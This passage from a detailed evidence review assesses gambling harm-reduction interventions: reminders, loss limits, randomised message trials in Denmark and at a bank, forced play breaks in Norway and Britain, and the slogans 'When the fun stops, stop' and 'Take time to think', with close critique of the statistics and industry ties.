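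However, 50% is the wrong benchmark, because a result above 50% would be expected even if the reminder did nothing. If ten similar players receive no reminder, and nine lose 1,000 kroner while one loses 11,000, their average loss is 2,000 kroner, so nine of the ten lost less than average. Real gambling data are lopsided in the same way. In the control group of Auer and Griffiths's 2016 experiment, theoretical loss rose by 58% on average from one week to the next, yet in at least three-quarters of cases it rose by 37% or less, or fell. The comparison of average growth avoids this problem, but a few heavy spenders can greatly change an average, and the researchers did not test whether that difference was significant.

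A more basic problem is that the researchers matched players on spending but not on the size of their limit, and people with low limits are more likely to reach 80% of them. The matched players who received reminders had an average limit of 1,252 kroner. Auer and Griffiths (2019) report in *Predicting Limit-Setting Behavior of Gamblers Using Machine Learning Algorithms* that the average among the operator's customers in the same months was about 5,100 kroner. A player with a limit of 1,252 kroner can't lose more than that in a month without raising it, and so has much less room to gamble more than a player with a limit of 5,100. The difference in growth between the groups could come from the limit, from the caution that led someone to choose a low one, or from the reminder. Auer and colleagues accept that their data can't separate the reminder from the choice of limit.

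*Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) shows that loss limits closely tracked later gambling among customers of Norway's horse-betting company. Customers whose monthly limit in 2021 was 5,000 kroner or less lost an average of about 3,100 kroner over all of 2023, while those with limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner lost about 40,200. These figures don't account for earlier spending, so they don't prove that limits explain the reminder study's result, but they make that explanation more plausible.

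Players can also respond to a reminder by raising their limit. Of the matched players who received reminders, 27% raised theirs at least once between January and March. Among the tenth with the highest losses, 38% did. An increase takes effect at the start of the next month. In the following three months, 18% of all customers who had received a reminder changed their limit, compared with 6.7% of customers overall, and Auer and Griffiths report that the great majority of changes were increases. The reminder may have prompted some of these increases, but people close to a limit have a reason to raise it even without a reminder. The company had introduced its limit system only a few months earlier, so many customers may still have been working out what limit suited them.

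The study provides the least evidence about the heaviest gamblers. Nearly all of them had received a reminder, so the researchers had nobody similar to compare them with and had to drop 3,192 people. Reminded players as a whole had staked an average of 36,913 kroner in three months, while those who remained in the analysis had staked 6,035. Even among these lighter gamblers, the tenth with the highest losses did no better than the players they were matched with. The company's tracking software rated 23% of that group as high risk, compared with 3% of the matched players as a whole.

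### Who the triggers miss, and who ran the studies

A message triggered at 1,000 games rarely appears, since only 1% to 1.5% of slot sessions on the Austrian site lasted that long. Auer and colleagues assumed that these sessions belonged to the most heavily involved gamblers, but the number of games doesn't measure how much they bet. The message appears to someone who plays for small change all evening but not to someone who loses a month's rent in 300 spins. A personal loss limit is a better guide to what a player can afford, if the player chose it with that in mind.

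None of these studies could follow customers to other gambling sites. This matters most for at-risk and problem gamblers, who are especially likely to use several sites, according to British surveys cited in the Norwegian reminder study. Both operators also capped customers' spending, in Austria by limiting deposits to €800 a week, so the results may not apply to sites without caps.

The researchers had ties to the industry, which their papers disclose to varying degrees. The 2014 paper declares no competing interests, but its contributor notes state that Malischnig, who had the idea for the research, worked for the operator that supplied the data, and that Auer was a director of neccton. Neccton sells player-protection software to gambling operators, and OpenBet (2023), a betting technology supplier, later announced that it had bought the company. The 2015 paper also declares no conflict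 of interest, although it lists Auer's position at neccton and its authors wrote the message they were evaluating. The 2018 paper discloses more, stating that Norsk Tipping funded the work and that Auer and Griffiths both consult for gambling companies.

These ties are a reason to read the summaries carefully, but not to doubt the counts, which the papers report in enough detail for readers to work out the small absolute effects. The abstract of the 2014 paper reports that "nine times more gamblers" stopped, without mentioning that about 99% kept playing. The abstract of the 2018 paper reports "significant reductions in the amount of money gambled", although average spending rose in both groups.

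## The Danish field experiments with four kinds of message

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority had two gambling companies randomly assign customers to different messages or to none. This avoided the problems of the Austrian study, where the site changed its pop-up for every customer at once, and the Norwegian study, where the researchers had to build a comparison group by matching. The authority ran the experiments for Denmark's gambling regulator, in cooperation with the industry's trade association, and analysed data from 14,153 players.

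The casino experiment lasted about eight weeks from October 2020. The sports-betting experiment began in January 2022 and lasted 44 days, of which the analysis covers 33. Each site had a group with no message and three groups with one of these messages:

- The reality check appeared after an hour of continuous play.
- The healthy-habit tips gave advice such as "Do not gamble as a way to make money". Casino players had a one-in-three chance of seeing a tip each time they opened a game, while bettors saw a banner that rotated through the tips.
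- The high-activity warning, at the casino only, appeared at most once, at login. It went to players who were already among the more active and had recently started playing much more. It told them that this "could be the start of an unhealthy gambling habit" and offered an anonymous self-test.
- The activity statement, on the betting site only, appeared at login once a fortnight and showed the total staked and the net result for the previous 14 days.

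Both companies already showed their customers a reality check, because the trade association's code of conduct requires one. The association suspended that rule for the experiments, so the reality-check group kept getting the familiar message while the other groups stopped getting it.

The casino analysis included only people who had played both before and during the experiment. The authority also removed the 1% with the highest earlier turnover, which left 11,064 players. The betting site assigned people through cookies on their devices, so someone who used both a phone and a computer could end up in two groups. The authority dropped those people, the top 1% and inactive customers, which left 3,089. Removing the top 1% makes the averages steadier, but it also excludes some of the people most likely to be in serious trouble.

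### What happened to turnover

The authority measured how much each player's average daily turnover changed from before the experiment to during it, then compared the size of the change between groups. It repeated the analysis for the quarter of players with the highest turnover before the experiment, as a rough stand-in for people at risk. The table shows each group's change relative to the group with no message.

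| Players | Message | People | Change in turnover | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino, all | Reality check | 2,803 | +4.5% | 0.26 | −3 to +12 |
| | Healthy-habit tips | 2,722 | +0.3% | 0.94 | −8 to +8 |
| | High-activity warning | 2,857 | +8.9% | 0.02 | +1 to +16 |
| Casino, top quarter | Reality check | 689 | −9.7% | 0.23 | −26 to +6 |
| | Healthy-habit tips | 679 | −0.8% | 0.92 | −16 to +15 |
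| | High-activity warning | 699 | −3.0% | 0.70 | −18 to +12 |
| Betting, all | Reality check | 776 | +2.1% | 0.72 | −9 to +14 |
| | Healthy-habit tips | 770 | +5.5% | 0.34 | −6 to +17 |
| | Activity statement | 766 | +4.6% | 0.43 | −7 to +16 |
| Betting, top quarter | Reality check | 180 | −3.9% | 0.74 | −27 to +19 |
| | Healthy-habit tips | 186 | +8.3% | 0.48 | −15 to +31 |
| | Activity statement | 206 | −11.4% | 0.32 | −34 to +11 |

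The authority published the estimates and p-values but not the 95% intervals, which can be calculated from them. For example, the reality check at the casino had an estimate of +4.5% and a p-value of 0.26, which puts the estimate about 1.13 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Dividing 4.5 by 1.13 gives a standard error of about 4.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so this one runs from −3.3% to +12.3%. Rounding in the published figures can shift the limits by a point or two.

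The percentages are approximate, because the authority analysed the logarithm of turnover. Small differences in logarithms are close to percentage changes, but large ones are not, so −26 in the table means a fall of about 23%. The method also gives every player equal weight, so someone who goes from 10 kroner a day to 20 moves the average as much as someone who goes from 1,000 to 2,000. A positive figure therefore doesn't show that the group as a whole staked more money.

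The authority had expected casino players to gamble more once the reality check disappeared, but the data suggest that the message reduced gambling by at most about 3% on average. The result for heavy players is much less clear. Their turnover was 9.7% lower with the reality check than without it, but the interval runs from a 23% fall, which would be well worth having, to a 6% rise. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about ten times as many heavy players.

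The small average effect across all players could reflect a larger effect on those who saw the message, since each group includes everyone assigned to it, whether or not they saw it. If only a fifth of the reality-check group ever played for an hour without stopping, an average fall of 3.3% would mean a fall of about 15% among that fifth, and the experiment can't rule this out.

The betting results are less reliable than the casino results, both because they rest on smaller numbers and because they are inconsistent. An appendix repeats each analysis with the reality-check group as the point of comparison, and only the casino figures agree with the main results. In the main results, heavy bettors with the reality check staked 3.9% less than those with no message. In the appendix, the group with no message staked 14.7% less than the group with the reality check. Neither difference is statistically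 significant, but they point in opposite directions, and the authority doesn't explain why.

### The rise after the high-activity warning

In the Danish paper's results section, turnover (the amount people bet) rose by a significant 8.9% (p = 0.02) in the group assigned to the high-activity warning, and a fall of the same size would have counted as a success. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that no message had a significant effect on turnover.

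One could discount the rise because of the number of comparisons, though the authority doesn't make this argument. With six independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 26%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The rise's p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06 if only the three casino messages are counted, 0.12 if the three betting messages are added, and 0.24 if the analyses of heavy players are added too. The correction is slightly too strict here because the comparisons share control groups, but the rise is no longer clearly significant in any of these cases.

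The trigger gives a stronger reason to doubt that the warning caused the rise. Only players in the top 30% for time played could receive it, so roughly seven in ten people in the warning group had the same experience as the people with no message. If the warning caused the whole rise, the remaining three in ten must have increased their turnover by about a third on average, and by more if some of them never had the required jump in activity. That would be a large effect for one box that people could dismiss with a click.

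The rise also seems to have occurred mainly among players the warning was not meant for. Players who spend a lot of time gambling tend to have high turnover, so many of those eligible for the warning should be in the top quarter by turnover. Turnover in that quarter was 3.0% lower than in the group with no message, so the rise must have come from the other three-quarters, whose turnover was about 12% higher. Some of them may have been eligible, such as people who play for hours at low stakes, but most probably never saw the warning.

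Chance is therefore the most likely explanation. If the warning did raise turnover, it backfired, but that would not prove reactance, because nobody measured anger, hostile thoughts or a sense of being pushed. Some players might have taken the self-test, received a reassuring result and kept playing with less guilt.

The result still matters to anyone considering such a warning, because it comes from a randomised comparison on the outcome that the authority had chosen as its main one. Correcting for six comparisons widens the interval to about −1% to +19%, so any average benefit is probably very small. The authority could also check the result with little extra work, since the casino supplied data on who triggered each message and when. It could compare the players who were warned with players in the no-message group who met the same criteria. If the warning caused the rise, the difference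 should be large between these two sets of players and absent among everyone else.

### Messages from a bank

A bank, unlike a gambling company, can see what a customer pays to different gambling sites. In January 2026, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, published a randomised trial with 9,701 customers of Danske Bank in the United Kingdom. All of them had recently paid out over £150 more on gambling than they received back within four weeks.

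In November 2024, the bank sent two-thirds of these customers a message in its app. One version told them about free tools for managing gambling spending. The other asked, "How much do you think you spend on gambling each month?", and added that most people underestimate the figure. Both described the same two tools, a monthly spending limit and a block on gambling with the bank's debit cards. The remaining third received no message.

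About 64% opened the message, but fewer than 3% tapped for more information. Twelve weeks later, about 1% of customers in each group had a limit or block, including limits they had set before the trial. Only 57 customers set a new limit or block: 15 who got no message, 25 who got the message about free tools and 17 who got the question. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Over the 11 weeks of spending data, weekly gambling deposits were 1.2% lower after the message about free tools (95% interval −9.2% to +6.9%) and 3.0% lower after the question (−9.9% to +3.9%). Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also estimated the effect on people who opened the messages. For the question, the estimate was £104 less deposited over the whole period, with an interval from £225 less to £16 more.

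The Behavioural Insights Team is somewhat encouraged that deposits, net losses and the use of tools all moved in the hoped-for direction. This is weak evidence, because the three measures come from the same people and are closely related. Both messages also share a comparison group, so if those customers happened to gamble a little more than expected, both messages would look helpful. The results are consistent with a benefit of several per cent or no benefit.

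Customers had to write to the bank or phone it to set either tool. Collerton, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report*, suggest that this inconvenience explains why the messages changed so little. It may have contributed. Of the customers who tapped for more information, 31% in one group and 19% in the other went on to set a tool, but those customers were unusually interested to begin with, and nearly everyone else had dropped out earlier. Some may have stopped when they read that they would have to call, and others may not have wanted a limit. To distinguish these reasons, the bank would need to let some customers set the tools in the app.

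### Why laboratory trials look better

Activity statements allow the closest comparison between laboratory and field because researchers have tested them in both. BETA (2025), the Australian government's behavioural economics team, found that people on a simulated betting site staked 7.6% less after seeing one version of a statement and 4.9% less after another. According to the trial's registration, *Applying behavioural insights to online wagering*, participants had 64 chances to bet in "lab dollars". The Behavioural Insights Team's *How do activity statements impact gambling behaviour* (2023) describes a similar online experiment with 5,463 British gamblers. Collerton and colleagues report that these gamblers bet £3.00 a round without a statement and £2.79 to £2.95 with one, depending on its design.

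BETA's *Behavioural insights help people to bet within their budget* reports that Australian states and territories made monthly statements mandatory after the first of these trials. *Use and impact of government-mandated activity statements for online gambling in Australia* found no significant change in real betting frequency or deposits around the time the statements went out. That study tracked changes over time rather than comparing randomly assigned groups, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

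The Danish experiment was also too imprecise to confirm or rule out a small reduction from activity statements. Its interval for the activity statement, −7% to +16%, includes the smaller of BETA's two effects and nearly includes the larger. The field results therefore do not clearly disagree with the simulated trials, which found a small reduction.

The Danish results conflict more sharply with the older laboratory trials, which had a pooled effect of about 0.5. The Danish standard errors imply that individual changes in casino turnover had a standard deviation of about 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. An effect of 0.5 would therefore mean a fall of roughly half in a typical player's turnover. Nothing in the Danish results comes near that. Even the most favourable limit for heavy casino players with the reality check, a 23% fall, corresponds to an effect of 0.17. The comparison is rough, because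 weeks of real gambling vary in ways that a short session does not, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

Trial size probably explains part of the gap, regardless of setting. The simulated trials of activity statements each recruited or planned to recruit well over a thousand people and found reductions of 2% to 8%, whereas in the roulette experiment with 45 students, a message about losses halved the next bets. Selective publication and the tendency of small trials to overestimate effects would both produce this contrast. Selective publication is less likely in the field experiments, because a government authority that has persuaded two companies to take part has good reason to publish whatever it finds. The results fit an explanation based on trial size, but the comparison isn't a clean test of it because the trials used different messages and games.

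Laboratory participants also nearly always see the message, whereas the Danish averages include many people who never triggered one. The authority could measure how much this matters with data on triggered messages, which would also settle the question about the warning.

Its own preferred explanation is that people may not pay attention to an occasional unobtrusive box on a gambling site full of things designed to hold their interest. The Danish experiments can't test this, but other trials suggest that inattention is not the full explanation. Most of the bank's customers opened their message. In the French trial by Caillon and colleagues, the time people took to close blank boxes fell from 6.5 seconds at the start of the session to 3.8 at the end, but they kept boxes with words open about as long the fourth time as the first. They were presumably still reading the messages, yet the messages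 did not significantly reduce their stakes.

The messages may also have been too easy to dismiss, because a player can read one and immediately return to the game. The authority did not test a version that was harder to close. In its later experiment with 269 teenagers, small pauses did reduce social media use, so interruptions can change behaviour in ordinary life.

Prior exposure is easier to check. Customers of both companies had been seeing the reality check for some time and may have stopped reading it. If that were the main problem, the tips, the warning and the activity statement should have done better because they were new, but they did not. These data can't show whether people had grown tired of boxes and banners in general.

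Unlike customers, laboratory participants have volunteered and seldom risk their own money. No trial has randomly varied these conditions while keeping the message the same. The French participants also volunteered but gambled with their own money, and there was no clear effect on them. This suggests that play money matters more than volunteering, although a sample of 58 people is too small to establish it.

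The outcomes also cover different lengths of time. A laboratory trial typically counts bets in the minutes after a message, while the Danish experiments averaged turnover over five to eight weeks. A message that made people cautious for one evening would look effective in a laboratory trial but useless in the Danish experiments. The bank trial partly tests this possibility, because the researchers examined spending week by week. They found only weak signs of a fall just after the message and no sign of a lasting one. The Danish companies supplied daily figures, so the authority could look for a similar dip on the days its messages appeared, but it published only the averages for the whole period.

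## Forced breaks of 90 seconds to an hour

One click closed the Danish messages. A forced break makes the player wait, whether or not the message on the screen is persuasive.

The main evidence comes from Norsk Tipping, which already stopped its online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. Between 17 April and 21 May 2020, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues randomly assigned the company's players to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. The 21,129 players who reached the hour at least once had 156,989 breaks in total. About 60% of players were a control group and kept the existing break, because the researchers couldn't predict how people would react to longer ones. The other players saw a logout button on the break screen, and more than half of them also saw how much they had bet, won and lost that day. Players could not avoid the break by opening a session on another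 device.

Two papers report the experiment's results. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, from 2021, analyses every break. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, from 2023, follows the 12,510 players who also had a break in the month before, so it can compare their behaviour with how they behaved earlier.

### How much of the extra time was voluntary

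The main outcome was the "time to next session", meaning how long players took to bet again after a break ended. The 2021 paper measures from the end of the break, and the figures in the 2023 paper fit that definition. Before the experiment, players who tended to resume quickly had a median time of 0.17 minutes, or about 10 seconds, which would be impossible if the figure included a 90-second break. Including the break would also automatically make the result 13.5 minutes higher for a 15-minute break than for a 90-second one.

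The table shows this extra pause for the groups that saw no personal figures, along with their total time away (the break plus the extra pause).

| Forced break | Logout button | Median extra pause | Median total time away | Total time away, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds (control) | No | 0.5 min | 2.0 min | 3.7 min or more |
| 90 seconds | Yes | 0.6 min | 2.1 min | 4.5 min or more |
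| 5 minutes | Yes | 1.6 min | 6.6 min | 14.1 min or more |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 6.5 min | 21.5 min | 54.9 min or more |

Lengthening the break from 90 seconds to 15 minutes therefore raised the median time away by about 19 minutes. The longer break itself accounts for 13.5 of those minutes and the extra pause for the other 6. Lengthening the break to 5 minutes added 4.5 minutes, of which the break itself accounts for 3.5.

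Players' reactions varied widely. They were betting again within 1.2 minutes after a quarter of the 15-minute breaks, and stayed away for at least 40 more minutes after another quarter. Apparently, many people just waited for the break to end, while a substantial minority found something else to do.

Only some of the extra pause came from decisions to stop. Someone who makes coffee during a 15-minute break may simply come back late. One group had a 90-second break without a countdown, so its players did not know when they could bet again. Their median extra pause was 1.0 minute, compared with 0.6 minutes for players who saw the same information with a countdown. The group without a countdown had no more time to reflect, so late returns probably explain most of the difference.

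In another respect, the measure understates the effect of a long break. A player who was going to take ten minutes off anyway has an extra pause of 8.5 minutes after a 90-second break, but none after a 15-minute one. If longer breaks had changed nobody's plans, the extra pause would have been shorter after them. It was longer, so the breaks changed what some players did.

The forced minutes themselves also help if the aim is to reduce time spent gambling. Someone who plays in one-hour blocks and stays away for the median time at each break would spend about 97% of an evening playing with 90-second breaks, and 74% with 15-minute breaks. Even without the longer extra pause, the share with 15-minute breaks would be 79%. This assumes that the player does not stay up later to make up the time.

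### An increase of 1,863%

The 2023 paper divides players into "hurried" and "unhurried" by how quickly they had resumed play before the experiment. With 15-minute breaks, hurried players lengthened their extra pause by 1,863% and unhurried players by 966%, compared with the change in the control group. The paper concludes that long breaks had a stronger effect on hurried players.

Measured in minutes, however, the unhurried players' pauses grew more. Hurried players started from a median of about 10 seconds, so an increase of 1,863% takes them to roughly 3 minutes 20 seconds. Unhurried players started from 84 seconds, so an increase of 966% takes them to about 15 minutes, a gain around four times as large. The gap is wide, but these conversions are approximate because the percentages come from a statistical model of the logarithm of each player's median pause.

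The percentages surprised the researchers, who had expected hurried players to be more eager to resume after a long break. In absolute time, those players still came back much sooner. A quick return also doesn't clearly identify people with gambling problems. Hurried players triggered breaks more often, but they staked a median of 935 kroner in the hour before a break, compared with 1,165 for unhurried players.

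The 2021 paper estimates that a 15-minute break increased the pause by 809%, also from a baseline of well under a minute. The paper calls the pause after 15-minute breaks "disproportionately longer", but the difference is only slightly disproportionate, because tripling the break from 5 to 15 minutes roughly quadrupled the median pause.

### Stakes after the break

Hopfgartner and colleagues also compared how much players bet in the hour before the break and the hour after they resumed. The median change was a fall of about 20%, ranging from 17% to 23% across the groups. Reassuringly, break length made no consistent difference, so people who waited longer did not bet more heavily when they returned.

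The fall itself is weak evidence that breaks reduce betting. IAGR's *Research review*, written for an international association of gambling regulators, suggests that breaks may have helped people cut excessive wagering. But every group had a break, so nobody knows how much betting would have fallen without one. Play is by definition continuous in the hour before a break and often isn't in the hour after, which could explain some of the fall. Hopfgartner and colleagues mention a similar explanation, regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually extreme behaviour to be followed by more ordinary behaviour.

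Neither paper measures whether longer breaks reduced players' total losses over a day or a month. This is a serious gap because many heavy players were reaching the limit on losses from the company's online games, which was 10,000 kroner a month for each customer. The number of breaks jumped on 1 May, when people who had reached April's limit could play again. For someone who loses the full amount every month, a longer break may only postpone the loss. Outside researchers can't check whether this happened, because the data are commercially sensitive and not public.

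### A logout button and a statement of losses

One group had the same 90-second break as the control group plus a logout button, so comparing the two isolates the button's effect. The button lengthened the extra pause by an estimated 24%, or roughly 9 seconds, from a control-group average of about 38 seconds (calculated on the logarithmic scale). Some of that increase may be the time it takes to log in again.

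The published range for this estimate, 16% to 32%, is probably too narrow. The analysis treats every break as an independent observation, but players had more than seven breaks each on average, and one had 306. Repeated breaks from one player provide less information than the same number spread over different players.

Norsk Tipping also recorded what players did on the screen during 104,660 of the breaks. Players who used the logout button generally stayed away longest, and those who waited for the countdown returned soonest. This is weak evidence that the button itself keeps people away, since people who have already decided to stop are the most likely to click it. The share of players who logged out also rose with the length of the break. Break lengths were assigned at random, so the longer wait must have led more people to log out.

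A visible exit button therefore makes little difference in a 90-second break, but a long break gives people a reason to use it. The experiment can't show how much of the 15-minute break's result depends on the button, because no group had a long break without one.

Showing players their personal figures had no detectable added effect. The median extra pause was the same with and without the figures after 90-second and 5-minute breaks, and after a 15-minute break it was 6.7 minutes with them and 6.5 without. In one comparison, players who had seen their figures cut their stakes slightly more after a 15-minute break, but the researchers did not confirm this in their regression model. The figures may still have a modest benefit with the longest break, after which the longest quarter of pauses lasted at least 45.5 minutes with the figures and 39.9 without.

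Inattention could explain why the Danish reality check, which gave similar information without a break, had no clear effect. Inattention is a less likely explanation in Norway, where players had at least 90 seconds to read three numbers.

### After the experiment

When the month-long experiment ended, everyone went back to 90-second breaks, and most of the effect disappeared. It persisted only among people who had had more than nine 15-minute breaks. In this group, hurried players' extra pause was still 66% longer than expected, and unhurried players' was 60% longer. Based on the medians from before the experiment, those increases are about 7 seconds and 50 seconds, so even these players had not learned to take long breaks by themselves.

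About 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet after the experiment, which the 2023 paper interprets as acceptance of the longer breaks. The figure suggests that 15-minute breaks drove few customers away completely. However, it counts anyone who placed a single bet in the ten weeks to the end of July, which could easily include someone who had moved most of their gambling to a foreign site.

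Norsk Tipping adopted the 15-minute break for its online casino and similar games in December 2020. *Ekstra ansvarlighetstiltak forlenges* (Sletten, 2021), written for the company, reports that Norsk Tipping also cut the monthly loss limit on these games from 10,000 to 7,500 kroner, halved the daily limit and lowered the maximum stake on some casino games. The company's head of responsible gambling said it was hard to isolate the effects. By September 2021, the share of high-risk players had fallen, and Norsk Tipping (2021) credited the lower loss limit. The break may have helped, but those figures can't show whether it did.

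### Gambling terminals and simulated blackjack

*The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019), the earlier Norwegian study of 90-second breaks, used a matched comparison and drew on 218,523 sessions on video lottery terminals, which are physical gambling machines. Players spent more over the 24 hours after a break, but the length of their next session and the amount they staked in it did not differ significantly.

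The comparison is weak because it is between players who were forced to pause and players who chose to stop. The rule applied to everyone, so there was no group that played past the hour without a break.

Later papers from the same research group make the result sound worse than it was. The 2021 paper states that the breaks led to shorter pauses, higher stakes and longer sessions, but the 2019 abstract reports no significant effect on stakes or session length. Readers who rely on the later description would wrongly count the study as clear evidence that the breaks backfired.

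The student blackjack trial provides the better evidence for a harmful effect. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015) interrupted the game after 15 minutes. Students in the break groups had to read about Leonardo da Vinci for three or eight minutes, while the others answered a short questionnaire and carried on. On a scale from 0 to 100, craving to continue averaged 30.1 after the three-minute break and 38.8 after the eight-minute break. The paper gives an average of 2.41 for students without a break, but this must be a misprint, because its significance tests imply a figure of around 20.

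Irritation with the break statistically accounted for about 60% of the break's effect on craving. But the students rated irritation and craving at the same time, so the data can't show that irritation came first. Blaszczynski and colleagues also suggest boredom and reactance as explanations, but did not measure reactance.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the setting was very unlike ordinary gambling. The students played for points, with a $40 prize for each of the top two scorers, and had to sit at a desk and read an encyclopedia article. After another 15 minutes of blackjack, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted to continue.

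The Norwegian experiment did not measure craving, so it can't refute this result. Longer breaks may well make people want to play more while they wait. But in Norway they did not lead to faster returns or higher stakes, perhaps because players at home could log out and do something they enjoyed.

In another laboratory experiment, which Riley and colleagues review, a three-minute break slowed the betting of regular gamblers during a long run of losses. What people do during a break may also matter. *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* (2019) reports that interruptions requiring active involvement slowed players more than passive breaks did. Slower betting in a laboratory does not show that gamblers would lose less at home.

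Blaszczynski and colleagues recommend combining breaks with warnings or questions that make people assess their own gambling. The Norwegian results do not support adding a statement of wins and losses, though nobody tested a question in Norway. Blaszczynski and colleagues also cite a break that serves the company: the mobile game Candy Crush makes players who run out of lives wait unless they pay to continue.

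### An hour's break after ten deposits

The online gambling operator Skillonnet imposed the longest break. On 19 August 2021, it began blocking British customers from playing or depositing for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit of the day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, by Auer and Griffiths, compares the 27 days before and after the change. The data cover 2,021 players, who reached ten deposits on 2,994 occasions.

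| After the tenth deposit | Before the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited again that day | 73% | 32% |
| Bet again that day | 99.9% | 55% |
| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |

According to the paper's abstract, the share who stopped depositing "as a consequence" of the break rose from 27% to 68%. But 27% stopped without any break, so the estimated effect is the difference of 41 percentage points, which is still far larger than any effect in the studies of messages.

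Customers were not randomly assigned, so something else could have changed in August, though that is unlikely to explain such a large and sudden drop. A bigger problem is that the study stops counting each day at midnight. Someone who makes a tenth deposit at 11:15 p.m. can't play again until 12:15 a.m., so they count as having stopped for the day even if they return the moment the break ends. The paper does not separate these people from those who could have returned before midnight and chose not to.

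The fall in betting is also partly a result of when the break began. Before the rule, people almost always bet the money they had just deposited, which explains the 99.9%. Under the rule, the break began as soon as someone made a tenth deposit, while that money was still in the account. The leftover money could explain why more people bet the next day even though no more of them deposited. This rise in next-day betting was statistically significant, yet the paper's conclusion states that the break did not affect gambling on the next day.

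Auer and Griffiths found no significant difference in deposits, bets or playing time about three weeks later. In their results section, 48.9% of customers who had a break early in the period were still betting at the end of it, compared with 41.2% of similar customers before the rule. If these figures are right, the break did not drive customers away. Auer and Griffiths nevertheless conclude that it reduced customer loyalty, apparently because they swapped the two figures.

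### What sets off the break

The British break stopped far more people for the day than a message does, but this may be because of what triggered it rather than its length. Ten deposits in a day suggest that someone keeps deciding to spend more, whereas an hour of play may cost very little. A break at the moment of depositing also interrupts a decision about money. Nobody has randomly assigned players to different triggers with the same length of break, so we don't know how much the trigger matters. The Norwegian experiment can support a 15-minute break over a 90-second one, but it can't show that the break should come after an hour of play. Gambling machines in New Zealand, for instance, must interrupt play at irregular intervals, at least once every 30 minutes, according to IAGR's review.

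Forced breaks also depend on software that measures playing time correctly. Norwegian rules now require a break of at least 15 minutes after an hour of play on Norsk Tipping's online casino. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), a decision by the country's gambling regulator, describes a customer who played for nearly two hours in August 2025 without being stopped. The customer had reached the one-hour mark during a 43-minute bonus round, which the software treated as a break because it did not register bets in that round as play.

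Norsk Tipping withdrew the two games with this fault, but long bonus rounds in other games could still have the same effect. The company argued that the rules did not define "an hour's play". Lotteritilsynet replied that the phrase has its ordinary meaning and that the rule's purpose is to give players a real break. It accepted that stopping someone during a bonus round is undesirable and that such long rounds are rare, but ordered the company to fix the problem by 15 November 2026 or pay 15,000 kroner a day.

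## How wording changes the response, and when warnings backfire

A forced break stops players whether or not they read the screen, but a slogan depends entirely on its wording. From 2014, British gambling companies mostly used "When the fun stops, stop", which appeared in betting-shop windows, on websites and in television adverts. In October 2021, most of the industry switched to "Take time to think". Independent researchers have tested both slogans on people betting real money that the researchers supplied.

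### Two British slogans

*No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, describes three experiments on the older slogan. In the first, about 500 football fans saw gambling adverts and could then place up to nine 10p bets on the FA Cup final or keep the money. Fans whose adverts carried the slogan took 41.3% of the bets, and the others took 37.8%. The Drum's *Anti-gambling slogan proves useless in efforts to change behaviour* (2019) reported that people who saw the slogan "ended up betting greater amounts". That is correct, but they bet about 3p more per person, or a third of a bet.

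The industry objected that the researchers had left out the logos that normally appear with the slogan, that the stakes were too small, and that people were not betting their own money. For the next two experiments, the researchers took updated versions of the slogan from an industry website. Participants could keep or gamble a £3 bonus they had earned in an earlier task. In one experiment, 1,500 people could play online roulette and saw a yellow version of the slogan, a black-and-white version or none. In the other, 1,000 people could bet on football and saw the yellow version or none.

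The researchers chose three outcomes in advance: whether people gambled at all, whether those who gambled bet everything, and what share of the bonus the remaining gamblers bet. They found no credible reduction in any of these. The only clear difference was that, among roulette players who bet some but not all of their bonus, those who saw the slogan bet a larger share. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) for this difference excluded zero.

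The backfire deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards, because the researchers had chosen this outcome beforehand, but it is still weak evidence. The two experiments involved nine comparisons, since the roulette players saw two versions of the slogan. If the slogan did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero. The outcome also leaves out everyone who bet nothing or everything, so if the slogan changed who remained, their average could rise without anyone betting more.

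On the other hand, the strongest effect in each of the three experiments pointed towards more gambling, which would happen by chance only one time in eight. The results make a large immediate benefit unlikely, but they don't establish that the slogan does harm. In *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, Newall, Rockloff and colleagues (2023) note that the main version prints "fun" in larger letters than the other words. Some people may read that word and skip the instruction.

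*Evaluation of the ‘take time to think’ safer gambling message* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested the newer slogan, again with online roulette. Participants earned £5 by typing out distorted letters, and could keep it or bet up to £2 a spin. Of the 2,278 people in the analysis, 755 saw no slogan and 796 saw it on the screen throughout. The other 727 also had to close a pop-up of the slogan, which covered the roulette wheel, before they could play.

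Both slogan groups bet about 2 percentage points less of their available money than the control group, or roughly 10p on a £5 stake. People who saw the pop-up waited about half a second longer between spins, compared with an average gap of nearly ten seconds. The number of spins hardly differed. In every group, fewer than 3% of people asked to open the website of GamCare, a British support service. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

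The on-screen slogan may still have a modest benefit. Its 95% interval, derived from the trial's power calculation, runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of money bet to a rise of about 1.3. In an earlier roulette experiment with 1,002 people, a compulsory wait of at least 60 seconds between spins reduced the share by about 4.6 points. Newall and colleagues cite that result to show that their game can detect a real effect, and suggest that meaningful change may need something stronger than a message. That suggestion is plausible, but the slogan's interval includes a benefit as large as the wait's.

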